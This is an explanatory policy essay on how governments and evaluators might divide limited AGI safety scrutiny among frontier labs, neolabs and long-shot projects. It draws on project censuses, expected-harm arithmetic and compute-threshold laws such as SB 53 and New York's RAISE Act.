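# How to Divide Safety Scrutiny Among Many AGI Projects That Will Each Probably Fail

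## The many projects trying to build AGI, and what overseers must divide among them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. The leading developers, the few companies whose models are at or near the best available, are the most likely to build it. By a generous count, hundreds of start-ups, university groups and lone programmers are also trying, and most will probably fail.

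Governments, outside evaluators and funders who worry about what AGI could do have limited capacity for scrutiny, which here means any effort put into checking projects, including inspections, model tests, document requests, audits and experts' attention. Suppose a small inspectorate has 1,000 working days a year, about what four or five people can supply. If it divides them evenly among 225 projects, each gets a little over four days, which is enough to read some documents and ask some questions but hardly enough to test a large model. If it checks only five leading developers, each gets 200 days and nobody looks at the other 220 projects. To settle on something between these extremes, the inspectors need a rule. They could divide their time according to each project's odds of success, the harm its success would do, or the difference their scrutiny would make, and these rules can favor different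 projects.

### Counting the projects

Whatever the rule, the inspectors need a list to apply it to. The most careful attempts at one come from the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank whose director compiled the first: Baum (2017), in *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, found 45 active projects. Three years later Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum (2020), in *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, found 72, with a presence in 37 countries. (Both surveys define AGI more loosely, as AI that can reason across a wide range of domains.)

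The count of AGI projects had risen by more than half, but nearly all of the increase came from more thorough searching. When Fitzgerald and colleagues searched again for projects active in 2017, using better tools, they found 25 that the first count had missed, so at least 70 had existed at the time.

The 2020 census used keyword searches on Google, Google Scholar, LinkedIn, Crunchbase (a database of companies) and GitHub (a site where programmers store and share code). It also drew on the field's own journal and conference proceedings, older surveys and suggestions from readers of the first census. Crunchbase and GitHub were new sources in 2020. Of the 39 projects that had not appeared in 2017, 14 came from Crunchbase and 11 from GitHub; the old methods alone would have added only 13.

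The survey's criteria for inclusion were loose. A project had to be working towards AGI and to have shown some activity in the previous three years, even if only a blog post or a change to its website. Even so, the survey listed separately 39 outfits that described themselves as AGI projects but showed little or no AGI work. It suggests that some of these may have used the term to attract attention. Including them would make an overseer's list half as long again.

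Fitzgerald and colleagues call their count of 72 projects a lower bound. They searched only in English and only in public sources, so they would have missed a secret military programme or a company that kept quiet about its work. Six of the projects active in 2017 became public only later, and from this they guess that about six more were hidden in 2020. The largest gap comes from their decision to leave out projects that did only deep learning, unless a project said outright that it was trying to build AGI. Deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data, is the technique behind today's leading models, and in 2020 too many groups were using it to review each one. The list therefore includes OpenAI and DeepMind but omits many groups with similar skills that were less outspoken about their ambitions.

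Most of the listed projects were tiny. Thirty had roughly five full-time staff or fewer, 23 had between five and 15, 13 had 15 to 30, two had 30 to 50, and only four had 50 or more. These bands are approximate because they also reflect funding, publications and other signs of scale. The largest projects had over 100 times the staff of the smallest, some of which were one person's hobby. The top four were DeepMind, OpenAI, and two academic efforts in Lausanne to simulate brains, Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project.

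Nearly all the projects that the first census missed were at the bottom of this range. Of the 39 projects new to the 2020 list, 37 fell into the two smallest bands. An overseer can therefore be fairly confident of knowing the big projects, but the number of small ones it finds will depend on how long it searches, and there is no obvious point at which to stop.

Neither census estimated which projects could succeed. Fitzgerald and colleagues used size as a rough stand-in for capability and warned that it might mislead. They concluded from the hundredfold spread that policymakers may do well to concentrate on the larger projects, but they also allow that a small, underfunded group might get lucky and build AGI first. Both points are reasonable, but an inspectorate with 1,000 days cannot act fully on both.

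### The newcomers of 2024 to 2026

The second census is now six years old and included hardly any of the start-ups that journalists and investors call "neolabs", which have since become common. These companies put research first and raise money based on a technical idea, often long before they have anything to sell. Many have founders from Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic.

Ineffable Intelligence, in London, is a good example. David Silver, who led celebrated work on game-playing AI at DeepMind, launched it early in 2026. Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep* that the company raised $1.1 billion in its first funding round in April 2026, at a valuation of $5 billion. Its stated mission is to build superintelligence, meaning AI that significantly exceeds human intelligence. It aims to do this through reinforcement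 learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to earn a reward that its trainers have set.

AMI Labs, in Paris, takes a different approach from most AGI projects. Its founder, Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who used to lead AI research at Meta, thinks that language models are not truly intelligent, and his company wants to build systems that learn how the physical world works. It raised about $1 billion before it was three months old, according to Bloomberg Law's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding*. The company plans to do only research in its first year and to have "fairly general" intelligent systems within three to five years, according to *离开大厂的第一百天，他们成了独角兽* (2026), from the Chinese business site Huxiu.

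Safe Superintelligence is older and more secretive. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, announced it in June 2024 with "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". Radical Ventures' *The Rise of the NeoLab* reports that the company raised $1 billion within four months and was valued at $32 billion less than a year later, without publicly explaining how it would reach its goal.

Counts of neolabs vary widely and come from investors, who have an interest in the boom. There seems to be no independent successor to the 2020 census. Radical Ventures, which has invested in several of these companies, counts more than 40 that have raised $40 billion over about three years. It puts the funding of those pursuing general intelligence at $15 billion, against nearly $400 billion for the frontier labs. Leonis Capital, a Silicon Valley venture firm whose report appears in Chinese in Sina Tech's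 *当估值变成招聘工具* (2026), counts 119 neolabs and $94.3 billion raised since 2024. Its list includes companies working on humanoid robots, drug discovery and military autonomy, as well as Mistral, an established model-maker that already has about $400 million in annual revenue. Leonis gives no separate figure for companies that aim at AGI. Radical's narrower count is therefore more useful to an overseer. It suggests that there are at most a few dozen newcomers pursuing AGI, with less than a twentieth of the leading developers' funding.

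Headcount is also a poor guide to these companies' capabilities. Huxiu reports that Recursive Superintelligence, which wants AI to take over the work of improving AI, raised $650 million with fewer than 30 people. By headcount, it would have fallen in the middle band of the 2020 census, alongside university projects with a small fraction of its budget. New companies can also become large. Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, after Fitzgerald and colleagues compiled their list, and it is now among the leading developers.

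Radical Ventures expects most neolabs never to reach the frontier, but thinks the one that does may pay for all the rest. Overseers face a similar problem, because most projects will probably fail but one that succeeds could cause a large loss. An investor can buy a small stake in forty companies and wait, but an inspector who spends one day at each may learn nothing about any of them.

### Chance, harm and expected harm

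A project's chance of success, p, is the probability that it builds AGI in the period considered, whether or not it does so first. A long shot is an AGI project with, on informed guesses, well under a 1% chance of success. Conditional harm, H, is the expected harm if the project succeeds and nobody has scrutinised it. H is an average over all possible outcomes, whether the AGI is handled well or badly, so a project with twice another's H may be twice as likely to cause a given disaster, or equally likely to cause one twice as bad.

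Multiplying the two gives expected harm:

expected harm = p × H

This measures what is at stake in a project when nobody checks it. The marginal effect of scrutiny is the expected harm that one more unit of scrutiny, such as another day, would remove. It can be small even when a great deal is at stake, perhaps because others have already examined the project closely or because its managers would ignore whatever the inspector found.

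The words "whether or not it does so first" matter because several projects can build AGI one after another. Their chances of success can therefore add up to more than 100%, although their chances of being first cannot. A small group could build AGI five years after the leaders, using cheaper computers and methods that others have published. Someone who considers only which project will be first is assuming that such latecomers are harmless. They would matter much less if the first AGI let its owners prevent any others, or gave everyone good defences, but that is a reason to lower their H, not their p.

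Expected harm, defined this way, also leaves out the harm a project can do without reaching AGI. It may be enough for a system to be able to break into well-defended computer networks, or guide an amateur through making a pathogen, even if it is poor at most other work. Recursive Superintelligence could fall well short of AGI and still automate enough research to speed up everybody else. Others can also reuse a failed project's work. Of the 72 projects in the 2020 census, 33 had put at least some of their source code online, and Radical Ventures treats absorption by a larger company as the usual outcome for a neolab. So p × H understates the case for looking at a project whose partial results would be dangerous or easy to reuse, though it is still the simplest common measure for comparing a company of thousands with a hobbyist.

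### An illustrative portfolio

The following numbers are invented, only to compare the rules on the same case. Harm is measured in arbitrary units, where 1 is the expected harm if a leading developer builds AGI and nobody has scrutinised it.

| Group | Projects | Chance of success (p) | Conditional harm (H) | Expected harm per project | Expected harm of the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading developers | 5 | 10% | 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
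| Middling projects | 20 | 1% | 2 | 0.02 | 0.4 |
| Long shots | 200 | 0.05% | 5 | 0.0025 | 0.5 |

The inspectors have 1,000 days of scrutiny to divide among all 225 projects. H is higher in the lower rows of the table on the assumption that smaller and poorer projects take fewer precautions, which is open to dispute. A neolab with a billion dollars might belong in the middle row, and a programmer working alone at weekends in the bottom row.

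Each leading developer carries as much expected harm as five middling projects or 40 long shots. The three groups carry almost equal expected harm in total, and the 200 long shots together match the five leaders exactly. An inspector choosing which project to visit next will care about the figure for each project, while a government deciding whether it can safely ignore a whole class of project will care about the group total.

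The near-tie depends on the numbers chosen and is easily broken. If each leading developer had a 50% chance in the same period, that group's total would be 2.5, five times that of the long shots. If each long shot had a one in 1,000 chance, instead of the table's one in 2,000, their total would be 1.0, twice that of the leaders.

It also matters how many of the projects the inspectors know about. Baum found 45 of the 70 or more projects that existed in 2017. If the inspectors missed long shots at the same rate, they would know about roughly 129 of the 200, with a combined expected harm of 0.32. The other 0.18 would come from projects they had never heard of.

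## The case for watching the projects most likely to succeed

The simplest rule is to divide scrutiny according to the odds of success, with inspectors spending most of their time on the few projects that could plausibly build AGI soon and little on the rest. The leading developers are also easy to identify, while an inspectorate may never finish listing the projects that are unlikely to succeed. Fitzgerald and colleagues leaned toward this approach in 2020, writing that "policymaking may benefit from a focus on larger projects".

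The gap between large and small projects has grown far wider since, at least in compute, the processing power that developers use to train and run their models. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, by Josh You and published by the research group Epoch AI, puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. At that rate, Anthropic spends the equivalent of Ineffable Intelligence's entire $1.1 billion funding round about every ten days. The few companies with the most compute can also pay for the most researchers and data. If AGI comes from more of what has worked so far, it will probably come from one of them.

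### The head start of the largest spenders

What costs a fortune to train today may be within a hobbyist's means in a few years. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, accept this and still think that the largest spenders deserve the most scrutiny. In their model, a developer's money buys a number of arithmetic operations, and those operations produce an AI model with a certain level of performance:

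performance = f_a(f_h(investment))

Here f_h converts dollars into operations and depends on the price of hardware, while f_a converts operations into performance and depends on the quality of the algorithms. Both improve with time. Training a system to sort a standard set of photographs with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021, so the cost halved about every six months.

These improvements make a given level of performance cheaper to reach (the access effect, in Pilz and colleagues' terms) and increase the performance that a given budget buys (the performance effect). Both effects benefit large developers as well as small ones. Suppose a dangerous ability appears once a model reaches a certain level of performance. The largest spender reaches that level first, a mid-sized company follows when costs have fallen further, and eventually an individual can reach it too. By then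 the largest spender has developed abilities that nobody else has.

Pilz and colleagues define the critical period as the time between the first discovery of a dangerous ability and its spread to careless or malicious people. Governments can use this period to prepare only if they know what the leading developers have found. They could then, for example, tighten checks on orders for synthetic DNA or pay for the leaders' models to find and fix software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. So inspecting a leading developer can also reduce the conditional harm, H, of long shots that succeed later, even if no inspector visits them.

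The model has limits, most of them acknowledged in the paper. Leaders lose their advantage wherever extra performance stops being useful. Some dangerous tools also need little compute. Training AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth as many operations as training GPT-3, a language model from the same year. And if a leader publishes its AI model's parameters (the numbers that training produces) or has them stolen, the critical period ends at once.

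For long shots, the most important assumption is that everybody has access to the same improvements. When Pilz and colleagues relax it, they favour the leaders, because large companies employ the most researchers and increasingly keep their discoveries to themselves. But a small group could also make a discovery and keep it secret. AMI Labs is betting that language models are the wrong approach, and if it is right, the leaders' spending on them may give them much less of an advantage. The leaders could copy a better method once they knew of it, but its inventors might already have used it by then.

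How far to concentrate on the leaders also depends on how long their head start lasts. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed for a given level of ability about sixfold a year. If that continued and the methods became public, a project with a thousandth of a leader's compute could match the leader's present models in a little under four years, though secrecy would lengthen the lag and theft would shorten it. An inspectorate planning for the next two years can therefore focus almost entirely on the leaders, but a ten-year plan also has to cover imitators, because a leader that built AGI in year three might have hundreds of them by year seven or eight.

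### Deep inspections and small teams

Before inspectors can learn anything useful about a developer, they have to negotiate access, learn how the company trains and uses its models, and get to know the staff well enough to notice when an answer is incomplete. Suppose, for illustration, that this set-up takes ten days at any project. If inspectors split their time evenly among all the projects, they would never get past the set-up at any of them, while spending all their time on the five leading developers would give them 950 useful days. Inspectors would need less time to understand a five-person start-up, so the real difference is smaller, but it still favors concentrating on the leading developers.

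Outsiders also cannot see some of the most important facts about a leading developer. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies report how much of their AI research AI performs, how well people oversee the AI agents working on company systems, and how the company allocates its compute. Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams, to verify safety practices and report incidents. This is only a plan, written by the company that would be inspected, but it suggests that a thorough inspection would require extensive access and considerable time.

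Few governments have the people for many such inspections. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, argue that effective oversight of AI systems that act on their own takes deep technical expertise and costly institutions, which governments struggle to provide. An inspectorate with only a few experts has good reason to keep them together. They can also reuse what they learn at the leading projects, since a test they develop for a leading model this year may suit a small company's model three years later.

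Scrutiny also burdens small projects more than large ones. One full-time compliance officer would be a fifth of the staff of a five-person project, but only a thousandth of the staff of a thousand-person company. Many projects in the 2020 census had five people or fewer. Fry (2025), in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, traces the popularity of ranking firms by risk to Britain in the 1990s, when many people thought that over-regulation was holding back industry. Ranking let regulators who were short of time concentrate on the most serious risks and leave other firms freer to work.

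How much scrutiny slows innovation depends on the kind of scrutiny. A short form or a phone call once a year would hardly slow anyone down, but a duty to write, publish and annually revise a safety plan might end a project run by two people in their spare time. The harm to innovation is therefore a good argument against giving small projects the same duties as large ones, but a weak one for ignoring them.

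Scrutiny may also draw attention to an idea. If inspectors visit an obscure group three times in a year, competitors may conclude that officials think its method could work, and an official list of promising long shots would help anyone hoping to copy one. There seems to be no direct evidence of how often this happens in AI. Confidentiality would reduce the risk, and California already exempts reports of serious AI incidents from its public-records law.

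Overseers can also leave some small projects to people closer to them. Fitzgerald and colleagues suggest that the review boards many universities already use to evaluate risky research could play an important role for academic AGI projects. These boards would take up none of the central inspectorate's time, though their members may know little about AGI.

### Dividing 1,000 days by the odds

To follow the odds exactly, an inspectorate adds up the chances of success of all its projects and gives each project its share of the total:

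days for a project = 1,000 × p ÷ (sum of all p)

In the illustrative portfolio the leading developers contribute 0.5 to the sum, the middling projects 0.2 and the long shots 0.1, which makes 0.8.

| Group | Projects | Share of the summed chances | Days for the group | Days per project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading developers | 5 | 62.5% | 625 | 125 |
| Middling projects | 20 | 25% | 250 | 12.5 |
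| Long shots | 200 | 12.5% | 125 | 0.6 |

A leading developer gets about half a working year of one inspector's time, and a middling project gets two and a half weeks. A long shot gets about five hours, enough to read its website and one or two papers, and perhaps talk to the founder.

This is in tension with the argument for depth. If set-up takes ten days everywhere, all 125 days spent on long shots are wasted, and the middling projects get only two and a half useful days each. A strict believer in depth would give the 375 days for both groups to the leaders. Anyone who finds that reckless could instead pool the 125 days for long shots, give each one a two-hour check, and save the rest for the few that look interesting. The checks would use 50 days, leaving 75 for six inspections as long as those at middling projects.

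The formula omits H. A defender of the rule can answer that overseers know much more about which projects are ahead than about which would be careless with AGI, so leaving H out is better than guessing it. That is a fair point, but a limited one. Fry argues that the dangers of some AI technologies are so uncertain that nobody can calculate their probability or impact, and the same objection applies to a figure like 0.05% for a two-year-old start-up.

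### Where the law draws the line

Legislators have mostly chosen to watch the leading projects, usually by setting a compute threshold, a legal trigger based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, set the threshold at 10^25 operations. Regulators presume that a general-purpose model above this threshold poses "systemic risk", and its developer must assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, was the first model to pass the threshold, according to Pilz and colleagues. The rules for general-purpose models are separate from the Act's duties for "high-risk" AI systems, which the EU postponed in June 2026, some to December 2027 and others to August 2028, as Gardhouse and colleagues report.

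California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, uses a compute threshold ten times higher and adds a revenue test. According to AGORA's unofficial copy of the text, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a company is a "frontier developer" if it has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. It is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

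All frontier developers must publish a basic report on each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Only large developers must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, summarise their risk assessments, and report regularly on the dangers of models they use internally.

California's legislators said in the law's opening findings that they wanted to track the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". They also acknowledged that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks, and that the state may then need another law.

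The final version of New York's RAISE Act uses the same two tests. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Large developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and will share the cost of the office that oversees them. The state can fine them up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

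Illinois also has a frontier AI law, bringing the total to three states, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Congress could override all three laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June draft bill in the House, and *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft that would also override state AI laws.

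Under the revenue test, a neolab that raises billions but sells nothing cannot be a large frontier developer in California or New York, however much compute it uses. New York's first version instead combined the 10^26 line with compute costs of more than $100 million, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains. A neolab with $1 billion in the bank could afford to meet both conditions. The amendments then replaced this compute-based definition of a large developer with California's revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The change exempts start-ups with small budgets from the rules for large developers, as intended, but it also exempts Safe Superintelligence while the company sells nothing.

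Voluntary scrutiny is about as concentrated. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, graded eight companies in its December 2025 AI Safety Index: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI, Meta, and the Chinese developers Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai. It did not grade Safe Superintelligence. METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do, and Britain's AI Security Institute have both published tests of models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Outside evaluators usually need access to a finished model, and a secretive research company may not have one or may be unwilling to share it.

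### When size stops tracking capability

The main weakness of this approach is that overseers cannot observe a project's chance of success, so they use its size instead, and size is becoming a worse guide. Size was never a perfect guide. Two brain-simulation projects ranked among the largest in 2020, and neither is a leading developer today.

The best recent evidence comes from Anthropic. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), wrote on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released this year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. He attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms. On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) noted in *backslashN's Shortform* that the figure includes the later stages of training, and called the news bad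 for international agreements that depend on monitoring compute. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, pointed out that the very strongest models could have used more, because Kaplan wrote only "most".

That caveat matters legally because a single model above the line makes Anthropic a frontier developer in California, but the company must publish a report only for models above the line. Most of this year's Claude models would therefore be exempt, though some were among the best in the world when they came out.

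IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, drew the same conclusion. He said that a 10^26 threshold on its own may miss capable models, and that since June Anthropic has recommended 10^25 for large developers. He expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors because he believes Anthropic trains its models more efficiently. This makes the proposal easier to trust than most companies' advice on their own regulation.

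A lower compute threshold would soon be out of date. If the computation needed to train a given model falls sixfold a year, the rate Ho and colleagues report, a model that needs 10^26 operations today will need only 10^25 in about 15 months. Legislators could keep lowering the threshold, but each cut would cover more companies, including some with ordinary products that pose no danger.

Running a model is also getting cheaper. Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. A small group with access to a good model can therefore use it for far more experiments than it could a year ago, including experiments aimed at building a better model. However, the estimate covers the price of using AI, so it does not show that small groups can train leading models.

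Kaplan's figures weaken the case for compute thresholds more than the case for watching the leaders. The efficient models came from a company that spends nearly $10 billion a quarter on compute and infrastructure, and Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A company can spend that much without any single huge training run, because it also pays for serving customers and for the thousands of experiments that produce better algorithms. To match these models, an outsider would need the algorithms as well as the 10^26 operations, and Anthropic does not give the algorithms away.

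### Triggers other than compute

One alternative is to regulate models according to what they can do. The EU's AI Act already allows this, because the European Commission can designate a model below the compute threshold as a systemic risk if it is capable enough. But finding out what a model can do requires testing it, and the inspectorate cannot test every developer's models. The results also arrive late, when the developer has trained the model and may already be using it.

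A measurement taken earlier in training might help. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that companies agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. They would promise not to pass each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan welcomes the idea but notes that pretraining loss doesn't reflect the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. A developer could therefore make a model much more capable without changing its pretraining loss. The scheme also wouldn't cover long shots unless they chose to measure their own models and report the results.

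Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), would apply the trigger to the company instead of the model. A company that spends enough on AI research and development would then have to manage the risks of everything it does, including experiments and models that it never releases. Their proposal fits Kaplan's evidence well, because it would cover Anthropic whether its next model took 10^26 operations or a tenth of that. A spending test would also cover a rich neolab that a revenue test misses. Like every other test of size, it would still miss a cheap project with a very good idea.

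California will soon have to reconsider which companies to cover. By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, its Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions in SB 53. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, also treats this choice as one the state still has to get right. The law requires the department to consider whether developers can work out before training if a rule will apply to them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can check it. A compute test is simple and developers can apply it before training, but it is hard for outsiders to check because most companies keep their figures secret. Capability is hard to determine before training. Spending meets all three criteria reasonably well, at least for companies that publish accounts or share them with a regulator.

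### Signals for moving a project up

A rule that allocates scrutiny by each project's odds of success also has to adjust when those odds change. Fry describes a similar practice in European meat inspection, where inspectors examine an animal further if the first examination or information from the farm suggests a danger. An AI inspectorate could use its two-hour checks to look for easily observed signs that a project considered unlikely to succeed should move up to the middling group.

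Large purchases of compute are probably the best signal, because a project can't easily do without them. Pilz and colleagues note that a few cloud companies own a large share of AI compute, and suggest that these companies check their customers' identities and watch for suspicious activity. They could also tell the inspectorate when a small customer suddenly orders a hundred times its usual amount. Funding and hiring are easier to see. Ineffable Intelligence raised money and recruited staff publicly, and an inspector could have moved it up the list that week. The most informative signal might be a surprising result, such as an unexpectedly high score on a difficult test from a group with little compute.

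To raise a project's chance of success from 0.05% to 1%, a signal must be about 20 times as likely to come from a project that will succeed as from one that will fail. Suppose that 40% of the long shots that will eventually build AGI raise a very large sum beforehand, and that 2% of the others also raise that much. Among 200 long shots, about four would then do so. The pool of 75 days is enough to inspect all four as closely as middling projects, with 25 days left over.

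Nearly all of those four would still fail, since each now has about a 1% chance of success. The larger problem is that the other 60% of successes in this example never raise a large sum. Other signals would identify some of them. But a small team that uses borrowed computers, hires nobody and publishes nothing would give no signal, and an inspectorate that divides its time according to each project's chance of success would spend two hours a year on it.

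## The case for watching the projects that would do most harm if they succeeded

The opposite approach is to ignore each project's odds of success and divide scrutiny by conditional harm, H. A five-person team that has no safety staff and puts all its work online would then get more attention than a careful company with thousands of employees, although the company is far more likely to build AGI. The rule gives absurd results if taken literally, but it has a serious argument behind it. Inspectors can already see much of what would make a project's success dangerous, while they can only guess at its odds. Small projects often lack safeguards. And if an unlikely project did succeed, AGI would probably have turned out to be easier to build than most people believed, so other projects might soon succeed too.

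### Signs of danger that inspectors can see

Nobody outside Safe Superintelligence can say how likely its secret method is to work. Even investors seem to judge such companies mainly by their founders. Huxiu counts at least nine AI companies that reached billion-dollar valuations within six months of their founding this year, most with no product or revenue, and reports that investors do little more than read the founders' CVs before investing. An inspector can more easily find out whether a company has a safety team, who can copy its models, and whether it plans to publish them. Some rules for research on dangerous pathogens also start from what an experiment could produce.

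These facts affect H in different ways. A safety team may notice dangerous behaviour before a model reaches the public. Good security stops thieves from running a copy without safeguards. Open release lets anybody remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot take the model back. Open release isn't always careless, though. Fitzgerald and colleagues found in 2020 that some projects published their code because they wanted everyone to be able to do AGI research.

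A plan for recursive self-improvement, in which each AI system designs a better successor, is another warning sign, because such a project could become dangerous between two inspections. Recursive self-improvement is the most crowded field for AI start-ups this year, according to 樊 (2026) in *本周AI项目推荐*, a Chinese column on new companies that covers Mirendil, INT21 and rekursiv.ai. But nobody knows how much such a plan should add to H, and Conitzer (2026) argues in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* that researchers do not even have clear frameworks for thinking about the likely outcomes.

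Outsiders can at least tell companies apart on safety. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents and a survey of the companies. Grades ranged from a C+ for Anthropic (2.66, where an A+ is 4.3) to an F for Mistral (0.33). xAI also failed, and the reviewers saw no evidence that it had a meaningful safety team, so a large company can still look careless. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) is narrower but more detailed, scoring companies' written safety policies against 65 weighted criteria adapted partly from nuclear power, aviation and finance.

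No one has shown that a company with a C+ would handle AGI better than one with an F. The best grade was a D+ in the part of the index closest to H, which covers plans for preventing an existential catastrophe. Companies can also abandon safety measures, so an inspector would have to recheck these signs regularly. The panel criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or dropping pledges to pause if their models came close to danger limits. *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge, 2026), an August post for the campaign group ControlAI, cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had dismantled the team that judged whether its models were too dangerous.

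### Safeguards at small projects

In 2020 most AGI projects had no visible safety work. Of the 72 projects in the census by Fitzgerald and colleagues, 18 had dedicated safety efforts, 12 acknowledged the problem without working on it, and four dismissed it. The other 38 had published nothing that made their attitude clear. Fitzgerald and colleagues identified small private companies that were not active on safety as one of three main clusters. Only five of the 13 purely academic projects had at least acknowledged the issue, compared with 19 of the 42 purely corporate ones.

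A project's silence on safety is weak evidence of neglect, because a lone programmer may think hard about safety and never write about it. The census also does not break down safety work by project size. It shows that many small projects had no visible safeguards, but not how much worse they were than large ones.

Overseers have little to judge the neolabs by. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reports that 20 companies had signed an international pledge to publish policies for managing catastrophic risks, and 12 had published one by December 2025. One of the 12 was Magic, a small start-up, so a small company can write such a policy. Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines Lab and Reflection AI were not among the 12, and several of this year's neolabs did not exist yet. The Future of Life Institute's July index did not grade any neolab.

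Thinking Machines Lab's published *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* explains how to report security flaws in its systems and services, and gives a separate address for concerns about the safety of its models. An inspector can learn something about the company's security from this policy, but little about what it would do if a model turned out to be dangerous, and might learn more by calling the company.

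The leading developers may not be much safer. Two researchers told Fortune that the leading labs often run models internally without safeguards (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). Anthropic, like some start-ups, is pursuing recursive self-improvement. The Future of Life Institute criticises the company for this in *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), although Anthropic has the best grade in the institute's own index. The illustrative portfolio gives a long shot five times a leader's H, and this evidence doesn't show whether that ratio is about right or far too high.

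### A small team with a new method

The missing safeguards matter mainly if small projects could succeed. *Foom & Doom 1* (Steven Byrnes, 2025) argues that one of them could, and suddenly. ("Foom" is slang for an AI's leap from unimpressive to superhuman within days, weeks or months.) Byrnes, a physicist by training who studies how brains learn, believes that language models will never become AGI, however much companies spend on them, and expects somebody to find a different method that is closer to the brain's.

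His main evidence that such a method exists is the human brain. Its design must be simple enough to fit in the genome, and evolution had little time to change it after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Yet people with that one design invented farming, computers and rockets.

Byrnes then guesses that a team that found the method could train a system with human-level abilities from scratch on one gaming GPU, the graphics chip in a good home computer. Once the system was doing anything that looked like a step towards AGI, he thinks reaching superintelligence would take between zero and 30 person-years of work. Fifteen people could do 30 person-years of work in two years, which is also the longest he expects this stage to last. *AI 2027*, a well-known forecast that assumes progress through language models, allows millions of person-years for the same step.

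The difference comes from how the two kinds of system learn. Language models became useful quickly by imitating human writing. A brain-like system would have to work things out for itself, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did when it learned chess by playing against itself. Such a system might look useless for years while its inventors struggled with the basics, but once it reached human level, it could keep improving with little extra work.

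If Byrnes is right, a project's apparent distance from the frontier is a poor guide to its danger. FutureSearch's *The Neolabs Are a Bet Against Superintelligence* forecasts that three of six prominent neolabs will not reach the frontier until the mid to late 2030s. Even with such a forecast, waiting to inspect a project would be risky, because a team with Byrnes's kind of method could look a decade behind until shortly before it succeeded. He expects that tens of thousands of groups around the world could use the method once it was public.

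Byrnes estimates that more than 95% of people who work on AI safety and governance expect a smoother path through language models. One common objection to his view is that AI is so profitable that somebody would already have found a much better method. Byrnes concedes that such sudden breakthroughs are rare, but points out that it took a long time for anyone to put wheels on suitcases. He also cites the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematics problem that was still unsolved in 2025 despite a million-dollar prize. Some people expect language models to find the new method, in which case the leading developers would have the most AI to search for it. Byrnes doubts that language models will be more than a helpful research tool.

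Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, also replies that an AI can make up for being less clever than a person by running faster or in many copies. He argues that people should see weaker but useful versions of a new method before a superhuman one, and so have time to react. Byrnes answers that progress is gradual only if something holds it back, and he cannot think of a bottleneck that would let the method look impressive while keeping it from superintelligence. That is a reason to take the possibility of a sudden jump seriously, but researchers often discover bottlenecks only when they run into them.

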